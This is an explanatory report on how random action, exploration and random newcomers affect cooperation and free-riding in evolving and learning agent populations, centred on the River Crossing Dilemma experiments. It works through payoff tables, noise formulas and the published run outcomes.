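# Does random action help or hinder cooperation and exploitation in evolving populations of agents?

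## What do random action, cooperation and exploitation mean in an evolving population?

Agents that evolve or learn in a shared environment nearly always behave with some randomness. An agent may be a simulated robot controlled by a small neural network, a creature on a grid, or a player in a mathematical game who follows a single rule such as "never help". Researchers often add randomness deliberately, because an agent that only repeats its best known behaviour never finds a better one. In other studies, randomness represents the mistakes that real animals and machines can't avoid. In both cases, a random move can affect other agents, for example by spoiling a joint hunt or feeding a neighbour who did nothing. Over many generations, these accidents may change whether the agents that survive are those that manage alone, work together, or live off the work of others.

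Work on this question comes from artificial life, evolutionary robotics, multi-agent reinforcement learning and evolutionary game theory (the mathematics of how successful strategies spread). These fields use the same words with different meanings. "Noise" can mean flipping single moves in one study and replacing an agent's entire strategy in another, and a result about flipped moves may not hold for replaced strategies.

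### Evolving and learning

An evolutionary algorithm starts with a population of genomes, each a list of numbers that determines how one agent behaves, such as the connection strengths of its neural network. Each agent spends some time in the environment and receives a score, called its fitness. The algorithm then selects agents to reproduce, giving those with higher fitness a better chance. It copies their genomes and changes a few of the copied numbers at random, which is called mutation. The new genomes replace the old ones, and the cycle repeats. Events during an agent's life, such as a bad accident, can affect its fitness but do not change its genome.

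Game theorists mostly use a simpler loop. In *Noise and initial conditions*, a chapter of Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Sandholm's (2024) book on simulating evolutionary games, each player meets another at random and collects a payoff. Some players then revise their strategy by looking at another random player and copying that player's strategy if it earned more. Imitation thus combines selection and copying, and a small probability of adopting a random strategy serves as mutation. Any player can meet any other, so the population is well-mixed, with no neighbourhoods.

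In reinforcement learning the agent changes during its own life. A common method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate Q(a) of how much reward each action a will bring in the long run, and corrects the estimate after every move:

new Q(a) = old Q(a) + α × [reward + γ × (highest Q in the next situation) − old Q(a)]

Here α sets how fast the agent learns and γ how much it weighs the future. Each update changes only the estimate for the action just taken. Poole and Mackworth, in the textbook section *Evolutionary Algorithms*, contrast this with evolution, which judges a policy (the complete rule that maps situations to actions) only as a whole. Learning the policy piece by piece makes the search much smaller when there are many situations, though they grant that evolution sometimes finds solutions other methods miss. A random action by an evolved agent can raise or lower somebody's fitness, while one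 by a learner also gives it evidence that changes how it acts afterwards.

### Three games and their payoffs

In a social dilemma, each agent gains by contributing less, but all do worse if nobody contributes. The smallest version has two players, who each cooperate or defect, and four payoffs. Both players get R (reward) if both cooperate and P (punishment) if both defect. If only one of them cooperates, the defector gets T (temptation) and the cooperator gets S (the sucker's payoff).

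In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) count a game as a social dilemma when R exceeds both P and S, and 2R exceeds T + S (so that steady cooperation beats taking turns at defecting). Players must also have at least one of two motives to defect, greed (T exceeds R) or fear (P exceeds S). Leibo and colleagues give the payoffs below as examples and call the snowdrift game "chicken".

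| Game | R | T | S | P | Order | Best reply to a cooperator | Best reply to a defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | T > R > P > S | Defect (4, not 3) | Defect (1, not 0) |
| Snowdrift | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | T > R > S > P | Defect (4, not 3) | Cooperate (1, not 0) |
| Stag hunt | 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 | R > T > P > S | Cooperate (4, not 3) | Defect (1, not 0) |

The snowdrift game is named for two drivers stuck behind a drift, each of whom would rather shovel alone than stay stuck. In the stag hunt, two hunters can bring down a stag only together, and one who tries alone gets nothing. The stag hunt fits the everyday definition of a social dilemma only loosely, because holding back is the better choice only when the partner also holds back. *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats the prisoner's dilemma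 as the hardest of the three for cooperation because it combines features of the other two. In Leibo and colleagues' terms, the prisoner's dilemma contains both greed and fear.

A burst of accidental cooperation fades in the prisoner's dilemma and the snowdrift game, but in the stag hunt it can change the population permanently. Suppose a share x of a well-mixed population cooperates. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a cooperator earns 3x on average and a defector earns 4x + (1 − x), which is 3x + 1. The defector always earns exactly 1 more, so imitation drives cooperation out. In the snowdrift game, a cooperator earns 2x + 1 and a defector earns 4x. These are equal at x = 1/2, and the rarer behaviour always earns more, so the population tends to return to that point. In the stag hunt, a cooperator earns 4x and a defector earns 2x + 1. These are also equal at x = 1/2, but the more common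 behaviour earns more, so the population moves towards all cooperating or all defecting. A burst that raises x from below one half to above it can therefore lead to lasting cooperation.

Many models use the donation game, a special case of the prisoner's dilemma. Song, Shen and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Exploration enhances cooperation in the multi-agent communication system* as a game in which a cooperator bears a cost c to give the other player a larger benefit b, while a defector bears no cost and gives nothing. The payoffs are therefore R = b − c, T = b, S = −c and P = 0. "Cooperate" has a similar meaning for robots and grid worlds, where it also means bearing some of the cost of something that benefits another agent, whether or not anyone intends it. To exploit is to benefit from another agent's effort without contributing.

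Outside matrix games, cooperating or exploiting takes more than a single move. Leibo and colleagues argue that cooperativeness is a property of policies, and their two grid worlds show why. In Wolfpack, two learning wolves chase a prey, and when one touches it, every wolf within a certain radius is rewarded, so a wolf that merely stood nearby would get the same reward as the one that gave chase. In Gathering, two players collect apples, and each can fire a beam that temporarily removes the other. The researchers needed a proxy for defection in this game and chose how often a player fires.

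In reinforcement learning, "exploitation" has a second meaning, unrelated to free-riding. A learner "exploits" when it picks the action with the highest estimated value and "explores" when it tries something else. Poole and Mackworth use the word this way in their textbook section *Exploration and Exploitation*. Both senses can appear in the same paper. In *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning*, Goll, Heitzig and Barfuss (2025) warn that a temporary phase of cooperation between learners is "exploitable", and a few pages later describe a setting that shifts a learner from exploration to exploitation. "More exploitation" could therefore mean more free-riders or only less randomness. In the rest of this report, "exploitation" has only the social meaning, and picking the highest-rated action is called choosing greedily.

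### Where the randomness enters

Sometimes an agent chooses one action and carries out another. This is action noise: with some probability, chance replaces or disturbs the chosen action. In a two-action game it turns an intended defection into cooperation, or the reverse. In robot simulations an action is usually a number, such as a motor force, and the program adds a random number to it. Hollenstein, Auddy and colleagues (2022), in *Action Noise in Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use a rule that in essence reads

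executed action = chosen action + β × noise

with the result cut off at the limits of the permitted range. The factor β scales the disturbance up or down. The noise may be independent from one step to the next, which makes a robot tremble, or it may resemble the noise of the step before, which makes the robot drift and so carries it further from its usual path. In both cases the rule by which the agent chooses stays as it was.

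Chance can also replace that rule. In strategy exploration an individual drops its whole strategy and takes up a random one, as a mutant does in a biological model. Song and colleagues let this happen with probability μ whenever a player updates, and the player then draws one of eight strategies with equal chances. They are careful to separate this from errors in perceiving a signal or in responding to it, yet they also liken it to ε-greedy choice, the standard way for a learner to try random actions. The likeness is thin. A learner that makes one random move goes back to its best-rated action at the next step. A player that has drawn a new strategy keeps it until the next update, and in the meantime its neighbours can copy it. Nobody can inherit a slip. When a committed defector cooperates by accident and earns well from it, what the neighbours copy is still the rule "defect". (Random newcomers,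 agents with randomly drawn genomes that join an evolving population, also bring in whole strategies.)

Researchers now vary whole policies in large language models as well as in small simulations. In *Continual Test-Time Learning with Evolution Strategies*, Hao, Duan and colleagues (2026) add random numbers to a language model's parameters and let each resulting variant answer a question once. Most reinforcement learning methods for language models instead draw many different answers from one unchanged model. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025) reports good results from populations of just 30 variants in models with billions of parameters.

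Unlike evolved agents, learners have a reason to choose randomly: they must try actions they currently rate low, or they will never correct a wrong estimate. A learner that explores knows which action it took and credits the reward to that action. But if a disturbance changes the action after the choice and the learner does not notice, it can credit the reward for defecting to cooperation. This difference does not matter for an agent that neither learns during its life nor remembers its own moves, because a random choice and a random error in carrying out a choice have the same effect on its fitness.

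Payoffs are the remaining way in. The same behaviour can bring a different reward each time, because the environment is fickle or because partners differ. The imitation model of Izquierdo and colleagues contains plenty of such luck without anyone adding noise to it. Take the prisoner's dilemma in the table. A cooperator who happened to meet another cooperator has earned 3, and a defector who met a defector has earned 1. If this defector compares itself with this cooperator, it will switch to cooperation, although defectors earn more on average. Players in the model of Song and colleagues add up their payoffs against all their neighbours, which evens out some of the luck, but their copying is itself inexact. A player with payoff φ₁ copies a neighbour with payoff φ₂ with probability

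1 / (1 + exp(β × (φ₁ − φ₂)))

where β now stands for the strength of selection. At their setting of β = 10, a player who earns 0.1 more than its neighbour still takes over the neighbour's worse strategy in 27% of comparisons.

### Two formulas for random choice

Under ε-greedy choice an agent takes its highest-rated action with probability 1 − ε, and with probability ε it draws one of all its actions with equal chances. The random draw can land on the best action too. With k actions this gives

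probability of the highest-rated action = 1 − ε + ε/k

probability of each other action = ε/k

ε is the exploration rate for single actions, as μ is for whole strategies. *The Emergence of Cooperation in the well-mixed Prisoner's Dilemma* (2024) gives 1% to 5% as typical values of ε. When exploring, some programs draw only from the actions other than the best one, which, with two actions, doubles how often an agent departs from its best action at the same ε. Comparing numbers across studies therefore requires checking how each study defines ε.

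Softmax choice, also known as Boltzmann choice, takes the size of the estimates into account:

probability of action a = exp(Q(a)/τ) ÷ (sum of exp(Q(b)/τ) over all actions b)

A higher temperature τ makes the choice more random. At a very high temperature all actions are almost equally likely, and as τ approaches zero the agent always takes the action with the highest estimate. With two actions, only the gap Δ between their estimates matters, and the agent picks the worse action with probability 1 / (1 + exp(Δ/τ)). If the gap is 1, which is the defector's lead in the table's prisoner's dilemma, the agent picks the worse action 45% of the time at a temperature of 5, 27% at 1, and less than 1% at 0.2.

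The two rules respond differently to the size of the payoffs. An ε-greedy agent makes a disastrous random move as often as a harmless one. A softmax agent mostly avoids actions it rates as disastrous but wavers between those it rates nearly equal. Multiplying all of a game's payoffs by ten makes a softmax agent far less random at the same temperature, so a temperature means little unless the payoffs are also given. The copying formula of Song and colleagues is the same curve, with β in place of 1/τ.

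### Noise in training and noise in testing

Researchers seldom keep the exploration rate constant. Leibo and colleagues lowered the rate, ε, linearly from 1.0, where every move is random, to 0.1 over the course of training. Cooperation counted during such a run depends on both what the agents have learned and how randomly they still act, and the two change together. Separating training from testing solves this problem. In *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Weng and Lee (2026) ran each population for 100,000 steps. The agents learned during the first 95,000 while the temperature fell. The researchers then switched learning off, fixed the temperature at 0.10, and counted cooperative actions over the last 5,000 steps. For an evolving population, the equivalent is to freeze the genomes and run the agents again under chosen conditions.

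Hollenstein and colleagues trained single agents on six control tasks, in 14,400 runs with different kinds and amounts of action noise. At 100 points in each run they tested the agent twice, with the noise and without it. Across all tasks, more noise went with lower scores in both tests, but the correlation was −0.55 with the noise on and only −0.31 with it off. So part of the drop in scores came from the noise during the test rather than from what the agent had learned. In one task, in which an underpowered car must rock itself out of a valley, more noise in training went with better scores in the noise-free test (a correlation of 0.58). The study did not measure cooperation, because each agent acted alone, but the same method can be applied directly to cooperation.

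The right test depends on the question. Testing agents without noise shows how randomness changed their rules, while testing them with noise shows how well those rules work when agents sometimes slip. Researchers also disagree about what counts as the policy an agent has learned. Goll and colleagues note that it is usually taken to be the highest-rated action alone, but they use the whole softmax distribution because it describes what the agent will actually do. An agent that rates defection slightly above cooperation is a pure defector under the usual definition, but cooperates almost half the time under theirs.

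### Cooperation that nobody has learned

Measured cooperation can rise with the exploration rate, ε, even when every agent has learned always to defect. If these agents choose ε-greedily between cooperating and defecting, each follows its learned rule and defects with probability 1 − ε, and otherwise picks either action with equal probability. The population therefore cooperates in ε/2 of all moves, which is 2.5% at ε = 0.05, 10% at ε = 0.2 and 50% at ε = 1.

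The floor falls as the number of actions grows. With the eight actions of the Gathering world it is ε/8, so a player that has learned never to fire its beam still fires in 1.25% of steps while ε is 0.1. Randomness also hides cooperation where there is a lot of it. If a share x of the agents has learned to cooperate in a two-action game, the counted rate is

c = x × (1 − ε) + ε/2

which lies between x and one half. Turned around, x = (c − ε/2) / (1 − ε). A count of 12% cooperation at ε = 0.2 then means that just 2.5% of the agents are cooperators.

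Published results show this floor. In *Robustness and fragility*, another chapter by Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Sandholm (2024), players sit on a grid of 81 by 81 cells and copy whichever player in their neighbourhood, themselves included, earned most. Cooperation settles at about 32% without noise. It drops to about 15% when 4% of updates pick a random strategy, and to about 3% when 5% do. Random updates alone supply 2.5 percentage points of that 3%, so most of the remaining cooperators had their strategy picked at random. The noise here replaces strategies rather than single moves, but the floor is the same because every player updates in every round. Song and colleagues find that cooperation rises to nearly one half at the highest exploration rates, which they attribute to behaviour becoming random.

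Accidental cooperation benefits the recipient, so payoffs rise with the cooperation count. With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs in the table, the average payoff in a population of pure defectors is 1 + ε. At ε = 0.2, they earn 20% more than without noise. Higher average fitness is therefore no better evidence of a change in strategy than a higher cooperation count. To detect such a change, researchers have to switch off the noise during the test, count chosen rather than executed actions, or subtract the floor.

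The subtraction is harder under softmax choice, because the floor depends on how far apart the agent rates its two actions. At Weng and Lee's test temperature of 0.10, an agent cooperates in fewer than 1% of its moves if it rates defection 0.5 higher than cooperation, and in 27% if it rates defection 0.1 higher.

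## What happens when random newcomers join the population?

Random newcomers take some of the places in a population that would otherwise go to the children of successful agents. Programmers add them to stop a population from becoming too uniform. Cobb and Grefenstette studied this method in 1993 for problems that change while an algorithm works on them.

*Beyond Goal-Rationality* (Barnes, Ekárt and Lewis, 2020) tested the effect of random newcomers on pairs of simulated agents that share a world but cannot perceive each other. The paper calls this treatment "random action", which is misleading because chance never overrides a move that an agent has chosen. With newcomers, all 100 of the agents analysed reached their goal, compared with 50 without them, and the number that did so entirely through a partner's work rose from 22 to 54. Newcomers may have turned agents into exploiters, or they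 may only have given more agents something to exploit. The published figures mostly settle which explanation is right.

### A river and a costly bridge

The test world, the River Crossing Dilemma, is a grid of 19 by 19 cells with a river down the middle and an agent on either side. Each agent has two resources to collect, one on each bank, and cannot touch those of the other agent. Stepping into the water is fatal. Four stones lie on each bank, and two stones in the same water cell make a bridge, which either agent can then cross no matter who laid it. An agent's fitness is

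fitness = r/2 − 0.1 × s × (1 + s)/2 − f

where r is the number of resources it has collected, s is the number of stones it has placed in the river, and f is 1 if it drowned and 0 otherwise. The first stone costs 0.1, the second another 0.2 and the third another 0.3.

Barnes (2021), in *Interference and Volatility in Evolutionary Agent-Based Systems*, a doctoral thesis that extends the same experiments, sets out the payoffs below. They hold for an agent that collects the resource on its own bank and crosses whenever there is a bridge. (The 2020 article prints values lower by 0.5 where there is no bridge, because it leaves out the first resource.)

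| Stones the agent places | Partner places none | Partner places one | Partner places two |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| One | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Two | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Barnes and colleagues modelled the bridge-building task on the snowdrift game, and the choice between building a whole bridge and laying no stones fits that game. An agent does better to build if its partner stays idle (0.7 rather than 0.5) and to stay idle if its partner builds (1.0 rather than 0.7). Sharing the bridge is closer to a stag hunt. If each agent lays one stone, both get 0.9 and neither can do better by changing alone. But an agent that lays one stone beside an idle partner gets 0.4, less than the 0.5 it would get for doing nothing. Two idle agents must therefore change together to reach sharing, while exploitation only requires one of them to build the whole bridge.

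The builder in such a pair earns 0.7 with any partner or with none, so it is no worse off than it would be alone. It loses only the 0.2 it could have gained by sharing, although Barnes and colleagues describe exploitation as a gain at the other agent's expense. The two agents together earn 1.7 when one exploits the other, 1.8 when they share, 1.4 when each lays two stones, and 1.0 when nobody crosses. Exploitation is therefore fairly efficient in this game, and a rise in average fitness can come from exploitation as well as from sharing.

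### Agents that cannot perceive each other

Each agent has a two-layer controller. The upper layer is a neural network with six yes-or-no inputs. Four inputs indicate what the agent is standing on (grass, a resource, water or a stone), one indicates whether it is carrying a stone, and one indicates whether a half-finished bridge exists anywhere in the river. Four hidden neurons connect these inputs to three outputs, one each for resources, stones and water. An output of 1 means that the agent is drawn to that kind of object, −1 means that it avoids it, and 0 means that it is indifferent.

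The lower layer turns these preferences into steps. It has one neuron for every cell of the grid, and the activity x of each neuron changes according to

change in x = −A × x + I + (weighted sum of the positive activity in the eight neighbouring cells)

with A = 0.2. The input I is 15 where there is an attractive object, −15 where there is a repellent one, and 0 elsewhere. Attractive objects thus become hills whose slopes spread across the grid, and repellent ones become pits. The agent moves to whichever neighbouring cell has the highest activity. It picks up a stone by walking onto it and drops it automatically at the water's edge. Only the weights of the upper network evolve. The one element of chance in an agent's behaviour is the choice between cells of equal activity.

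The agents cannot sense each other, although they can sense a stone that their partner has dropped as a half-finished bridge. They can therefore cooperate with or exploit each other, but not intentionally.

Each shared world has two separate populations of 25, one for each starting corner. A builder competes only with agents from its own corner, so one population can keep building while the other keeps crossing without building. In the well-mixed populations of game theory, by contrast, exploiters compete with the players they exploit and can drive them out.

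In every generation, the algorithm draws three agents from a population, gives each 500 time steps, and removes the worst. In the plain version, a child of the other two replaces it. For each layer of weights, the child copies one parent in 95% of cases and combines both parents in the other 5%. Every weight then shifts by a small random amount. In the version with newcomers, an agent with entirely random weights replaces the removed agent in 10% of cases.

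So a newcomer only replaces a loser. In most game-theory models, random changes of strategy are as likely to affect successful players as unsuccessful ones, and this design avoids the damage that causes. A useless newcomer stays until it comes last in a contest, but its arrival does not remove the two agents that did better than the one it replaced.

A useful comparison is a third version, which Barnes and colleagues call "traditional action" after the sociologist Max Weber's category of doing what people have always done. In 10% of cases, the vacant place goes to an agent whose weights are each the population median for that weight. This interrupts normal breeding as often as newcomers do, but adds conformity rather than variety.

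The researchers ran each version 100 times with agents alone in the world, for 500,000 generations, and 100 times with pairs of agents, for 1,500,000 generations. They analysed only the population that starts in the top left corner and recorded the fitness of its best agent.

### Twice as many successes and twice as many exploiters

Newcomers raised mean fitness at the end of evolution from 0.546 to 0.70 for agents alone, and from 0.676 to 0.87 for agents in pairs. Median fitness in pairs rose from 0.6 to 1.0, the payoff for exploiting. Traditional action made no detectable difference to fitness, with means of 0.534 alone and 0.669 in pairs.

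Averages hide what the agents did, but Barnes also published the outcomes of the 100 runs in each condition:

| Condition | Never crossed (0.5) | Placed two stones (0.7) | Placed one stone (0.9) | Placed none and crossed (1.0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, plain | 77 | 23 | – | – |
| Alone, newcomers | 0 | 100 | – | – |
| Alone, traditional | 83 | 17 | – | – |
| Pairs, plain | 50 | 23 | 5 | 22 |
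| Pairs, newcomers | 0 | 42 | 4 | 54 |
| Pairs, traditional | 54 | 20 | 1 | 25 |

The thesis groups all fitness values below 0.7 together, but the published means and variances imply that every value in this group was 0.5. For plain pairs, (50 × 0.5 + 23 × 0.7 + 5 × 0.9 + 22 × 1.0) / 100 = 0.676, which is the published mean, and the same counts reproduce the published variance of 0.0416. Any other score among the 50 unsuccessful agents would change the mean, the variance or both. These agents collected the resource on their own bank and left the river alone.

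An agent's fitness is a weaker guide to what its partner did. If the agent's fitness is 1.0, the partner must have laid both stones. At 0.9, the partner may have laid one or two. At 0.7, it may have crossed without laying any stones, laid some itself, or never crossed, so the 42 builders in the runs with newcomers may not all have been exploited.

Both corners follow the same rules, except that the top left agent moves first, so over many runs the analysed agent should be the exploiter about as often as it is the exploited. There were 22 exploiters and 23 two-stone builders in the plain runs, and 54 and 42 in the runs with newcomers. In 96 coin tosses, a split at least as uneven as 54 to 42 happens about a quarter of the time. Both sets of counts are consistent with nearly every successful pair consisting of one builder and one exploiter.

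Exploitation more than doubled with newcomers, mainly because the number of successful agents doubled. Exploiters made up 44% of successful agents in the plain runs (22 of 50), 54% with newcomers (54 of 100) and 54% with traditional action (25 of 46). These differences could easily be chance. Sharing stayed rare, at 5 runs without newcomers and 4 with them, despite twice as many successful agents.

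### Newcomers as a better search

Newcomers helped even when an agent was alone, with nobody to exploit. All 100 runs with newcomers ended with an agent that could build, compared with 23 of 100 runs without them. This is as expected if newcomers mainly help evolution discover how to build the bridge.

Bridge-building is hard to evolve in small steps. Barnes, Ghouri and Lewis (2021), in *Explaining Evolutionary Agent-Based Models via Principled Simplification*, trace the difficulty to the original River Crossing Task, which Robinson, Ellis and Channon devised in 2007. An agent first has to learn that the river is deadly and then that it is safe to approach with a stone, and dropping a stone there brings no reward until much later. Robinson and colleagues found that evolution resembled random search unless the agents first encountered a world where the bridge already existed.

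The Dilemma eases this by putting one resource within easy reach, but agents can get stuck collecting only that one. An agent at 0.5 falls to 0.4 if it begins to lay one stone, and to 0.2 if it lays two and fails to cross. Only the complete sequence raises it to 0.7. Many small changes in the weights also have no effect, since each output of the network can take only three values. A child that differs slightly from its parents will usually do what they did or do worse. A newcomer isn't descended from existing agents, and although nearly all newcomers are useless, the algorithm draws about 50,000 of them in 500,000 generations.

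How long runs took to succeed supports this account. Barnes reports how many generations each run spent at a fitness of 0.7 or more. For agents alone with newcomers, the mean was 469,216 out of 500,000, which leaves about 30,800 generations without success, presumably almost all of them before the first lasting bridge. If every generation had the same small chance of producing a builder, an average wait of 30,800 generations would mean a median wait of about 21,300 and a longest wait, among 100 runs, of around 160,000. The actual figures were 23,000 and 166,400, so success came at a nearly constant rate, about once for every 3,100 newcomers.

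In the plain runs, by contrast, most of the successes came early. The runs that succeeded had found the bridge after roughly 130,000 generations on average, whereas a constant chance over the whole run would put the average near 240,000. After the early successes, the search seems to have stalled, as one would expect in a population whose members have become alike.

In pairs, two populations are searching and either can supply the builder, so the wait should be about half as long, or 15,400 generations. The actual wait was 11,200 generations, which is a little shorter than this simple account predicts but hard to reconcile with the idea that newcomers work mainly by disrupting relations between partners.

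The best proportion of newcomers remains an open question. Barnes and colleagues chose 10% after preliminary trials in which lower rates had little effect. They say that at 20% or 30% the newcomer treatment starts to resemble random search, but they give no fitness figures for any rate other than 10%. The waiting times suggest that even at 10%, finding the first bridge depends heavily on chance. This may help in a task where small improvements lead away from the solution, provided that the algorithm keeps the solution once it finds it.

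### Exploitation without newcomers

In earlier trials in the same article, both partners could already build. Barnes and colleagues took ten agents, labelled A to J, that had evolved alone under the plain algorithm. All ten had mastered the bridge by generation 50,000. Only 23 of the 100 later runs managed this in ten times as long, so the ten were probably chosen from runs that had succeeded.

The researchers first put the agents into ten pairs and stopped evolution, so their genomes did not change. Agent B exploited agent H, often failed beside agent G, and could not reach its goal beside agent F, while its partners did about as well as they had alone. Whether an agent builds bridges or lives off others' work can therefore depend on its partner, even when its genome stays the same. A bridge that the partner has already finished changes what the agent encounters, and the agent may simply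 walk across.

This complicates Barnes and colleagues' conclusion that agents scoring 1.0 have lost the ability to build, or never had it, and would be helpless if the partner left. Some probably would be, but a score of 1.0 shows only that the agent did not build on that occasion. Running the 54 exploiters alone with their genomes frozen would show how many could still build, but the researchers do not report such a test.

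They then formed 30 pairs from the ten agents and let each pair evolve together for 1,500,000 generations. Exploitation was the most common result. In every pair, at least one agent gave up its old way of reaching the goal alone. Agents D and G shared the bridge for about 150,000 generations, but G repeatedly crossed without helping to build, and D went back to building the whole bridge itself. Agents B and F were unstable for a long period, in which B often laid one stone and then failed to cross. They shared the bridge for a while, but in the end B exploited F.

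None of these pairs had newcomers. Exploitation arose through ordinary selection once a builder was available, because when a population's partner reliably builds, an agent scores 1.0 for ignoring the stones and 0.9 for laying one. Together with the steady share of exploiters among successful agents, this is the best evidence that newcomers supply builders and that selection then produces exploiters. Barnes and colleagues did not run the more direct test of adding newcomers to the same 30 pairs.

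The 30 pairs were also run with traditional action. B and F then settled on sharing, at 0.9 each, and D and F reached exploitation sooner, with less time at low fitness. But J, the builder, lost its skill for about 100,000 generations, and C, which depended on it, fell to 0.5 as well. Most of the other pairs that became exploitative without traditional action also did so with it. The good outcome for B and F is a single case, and in the 100 later runs with traditional action, only one agent finished at 0.9.

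### How much of the volatility is real?

Barnes and colleagues' main objection to newcomers is volatility. They measure it by tracking the fitness of the best agent in each generation and calculating the standard deviation of that fitness over the whole run, the sum of the sizes of all its changes, and the number of changes. The table gives the mean of each measure over 100 runs, with the median in brackets.

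| Condition | Standard deviation | Sum of changes | Number of changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, plain | 0.015 (0) | 1.4 (0.5) | 5.4 (1) |
| Alone, newcomers | 0.042 (0.042) | 2.3 (1.9) | 9.9 (8) |
| Pairs, plain | 0.059 (0.010) | 38 (4.6) | 150 (10) |
| Pairs, newcomers | 0.039 (0.041) | 1,002 (85) | 4,556 (188) |
| Pairs, traditional | 0.042 (0.003) | 27 (2.7) | 64 (7.5) |

A failing population can score well on all three measures, because one that never learns to cross stays at 0.5 forever and is perfectly stable. Barnes acknowledges this and recommends reading the measures alongside actual performance.

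For agents alone, the standard deviation of fitness almost entirely reflects how much of the run they spent with a bridge. The median run with newcomers spent 4.6% of its generations without one. If its fitness was 0.5 during that time and 0.7 for the rest, its standard deviation is 0.2 × √(0.046 × 0.954) = 0.042, which matches the published median. The plain runs have a median of zero because most of them never improved.

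In pairs, the standard deviation is misleading in the other direction. An agent whose fitness stays at 0.5 for half the run and then jumps to 1.0 has a standard deviation of 0.25, even though its fitness changed only once. Such late jumps raise the mean standard deviation in runs without newcomers. With newcomers, the jump comes early and the mean is lower, though the difference is not statistically significant.

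The number of changes is better evidence. With paired populations, newcomers raised the average from 150 to 4,556. Part of that increase must come from the 50 runs without newcomers that ended in failure and may have changed very little. But even if those 50 had contributed no changes, the other 50 would average only 300, a fifteenth of the figure with newcomers, so the failures can't explain most of the increase. In a single population, newcomers raised the median only from one change to eight in half a million generations. With two populations, a new type of agent in one can change what the best agent in the other earns.

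These changes may not amount to serious instability. The mean of 4,556 comes largely from a minority of runs in which fitness changed very often. The median run had 188 changes in 1,500,000 generations, or about one in every 8,000. The average change was about 0.22, close to the difference in fitness between building alone and sharing. Although their fitness changed more often, agents with newcomers were at or above the goal of 0.7 in 99.3% of all generations, compared with 37% for plain agents.

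The evidence for traditional action as a remedy is weaker than the article's subtitle, *Traditional Action Can Reduce Volatility in Socially Situated Agents*, suggests. The mean number of changes in pairs fell from 150 to 64, but this drop is significant at the 5% level only in a one-sided test (p = 0.049; two-sided p = 0.098). The difference in standard deviation is just significant in a two-sided test (p = 0.046), and the difference in the sum of changes is not significant in either test. By comparison, the effect of newcomers on the number of changes has a p-value below one in a billion. Traditional agents also failed slightly more often than plain ones, which by itself would make their fitness look steadier.

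### A different aid to search, with the same result

If newcomers affect exploitation only by making builders easier to find, any other aid to search should have a similar effect. A later experiment, designed for another purpose, allows this comparison. In *Behavioural Plasticity Can Help Evolving Agents in Dynamic Environments*, Barnes, Ekárt and colleagues (2021) added no newcomers but let evolution turn any hidden neuron in an agent's network into a switch, which outputs nothing while its total input is negative. An agent with such neurons can change its behaviour between situations without changing its weights, an ability that biologists call behavioural plasticity.

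This study used a larger network, with 18 hidden neurons, and evolved pairs for 500,000 generations, so its results without plasticity differ from those of the 2020 study. Pairs evolved beside either the deadly river or a "protected" version in which the water is only an obstacle. In a third setting, agents evolved alone beside the deadly river before they met a partner.

| Setting for pairs | Plasticity | Reached the goal (of 100) | Exploited the partner | Exploiters among successful agents | Mean number of fitness changes |
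|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protected river | No | 61 | 27 | 44% | 155 |
| Protected river | Yes | 97 | 46 | 47% | 854 |
| Deadly river | No | 68 | 36 | 53% | 174 |
| Deadly river | Yes | 94 | 50 | 53% | 373 |
| Deadly river, first alone | No | 73 | 32 | 44% | 321 |
| Deadly river, first alone | Yes | 99 | 50 | 51% | 1,130 |

Plasticity made far more agents successful. The number of exploiters also rose, but their share of successful agents hardly changed. Sharing remained rare, with between 0 and 5 agents in every row, and fitness changed more often. So the whole pattern seen with newcomers can also arise without adding random genomes after the start.

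The runs with agents alone support the same conclusion. Plasticity raised the number of successes from 37 to 77 at the deadly river and from 40 to 85 at the protected one. Making the water harmless added only three successes for agents without plasticity. Evidently, agents stayed on their own bank mainly because they had trouble finding the bridge, not because of the danger of drowning.

Better search may not have to come with higher volatility, however. *Overcoming Dynamicity with Plasticity* (Barnes, Ekárt and colleagues, 2022) summarises a further experiment in which some agents met a randomly chosen partner in each generation and others kept the same one throughout. The researchers also varied the number of environments. Plastic agents were fitter than agents without plasticity in every condition, and their advantage grew as conditions became more variable. Barnes found that in the most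 variable environments, plastic agents also reached their goals more often and with less volatility.

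## What changes when the agents' own actions are random during evolution?

Action noise makes some of the agents' moves go wrong but, unlike newcomers, leaves the genomes unchanged. Researchers could measure its effect by evolving pairs of agents in the river world at several noise levels, then freezing the genomes, switching off the noise, and counting how many agents build alone, share a bridge or exploit a partner. A search for such studies from 2021 to 2026, in the river world or a similar shared world, found none. In their later river experiments, Barnes and colleagues changed the agents' networks and the danger of the water, but the agents still carried out every move they chose.

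The closest recent work is *The Effect of Noise on the Emergence of Continuous Norms* (Anagnou, Polani and Salge, 2023), which simulated societies of agents whose norms evolve. Noisy societies were generally smaller and more selfish, and their members got caught in endless rounds of punishment. River agents can't punish or even perceive each other, so noise would have to affect them in some other way. The best guides to its effect are the game's payoffs and experiments on evolved controllers, most of which involve a single robot.

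### A partner that sometimes slips

Suppose first that chance affects only how many stones the partner lays. With probability ε, the partner lays a randomly drawn number of stones (0, 1 or 2) instead of its usual number. A partner that normally builds the whole bridge then lays two stones with probability 1 − 2ε/3, and one or none with probability ε/3 each.

An agent that lays no stones beside this builder gets 1.0 if the bridge is complete and 0.5 if it isn't. On average it earns

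1.0 × (1 − 2ε/3) + 0.5 × 2ε/3 = 1 − ε/3

An agent that lays one stone gets 0.9 unless the builder lays none, in which case it gets 0.4. On average it earns

0.9 × (1 − ε/3) + 0.4 × ε/3 = 0.9 − ε/6

The same method gives the other average payoffs.

| Stones the agent lays | Partner normally lays none | Partner normally lays one | Partner normally lays two |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 + ε/6 | 0.5 + ε/6 | 1 − ε/3 |
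| One | 0.4 + ε/3 | 0.9 − ε/6 | 0.9 − ε/6 |
| Two | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

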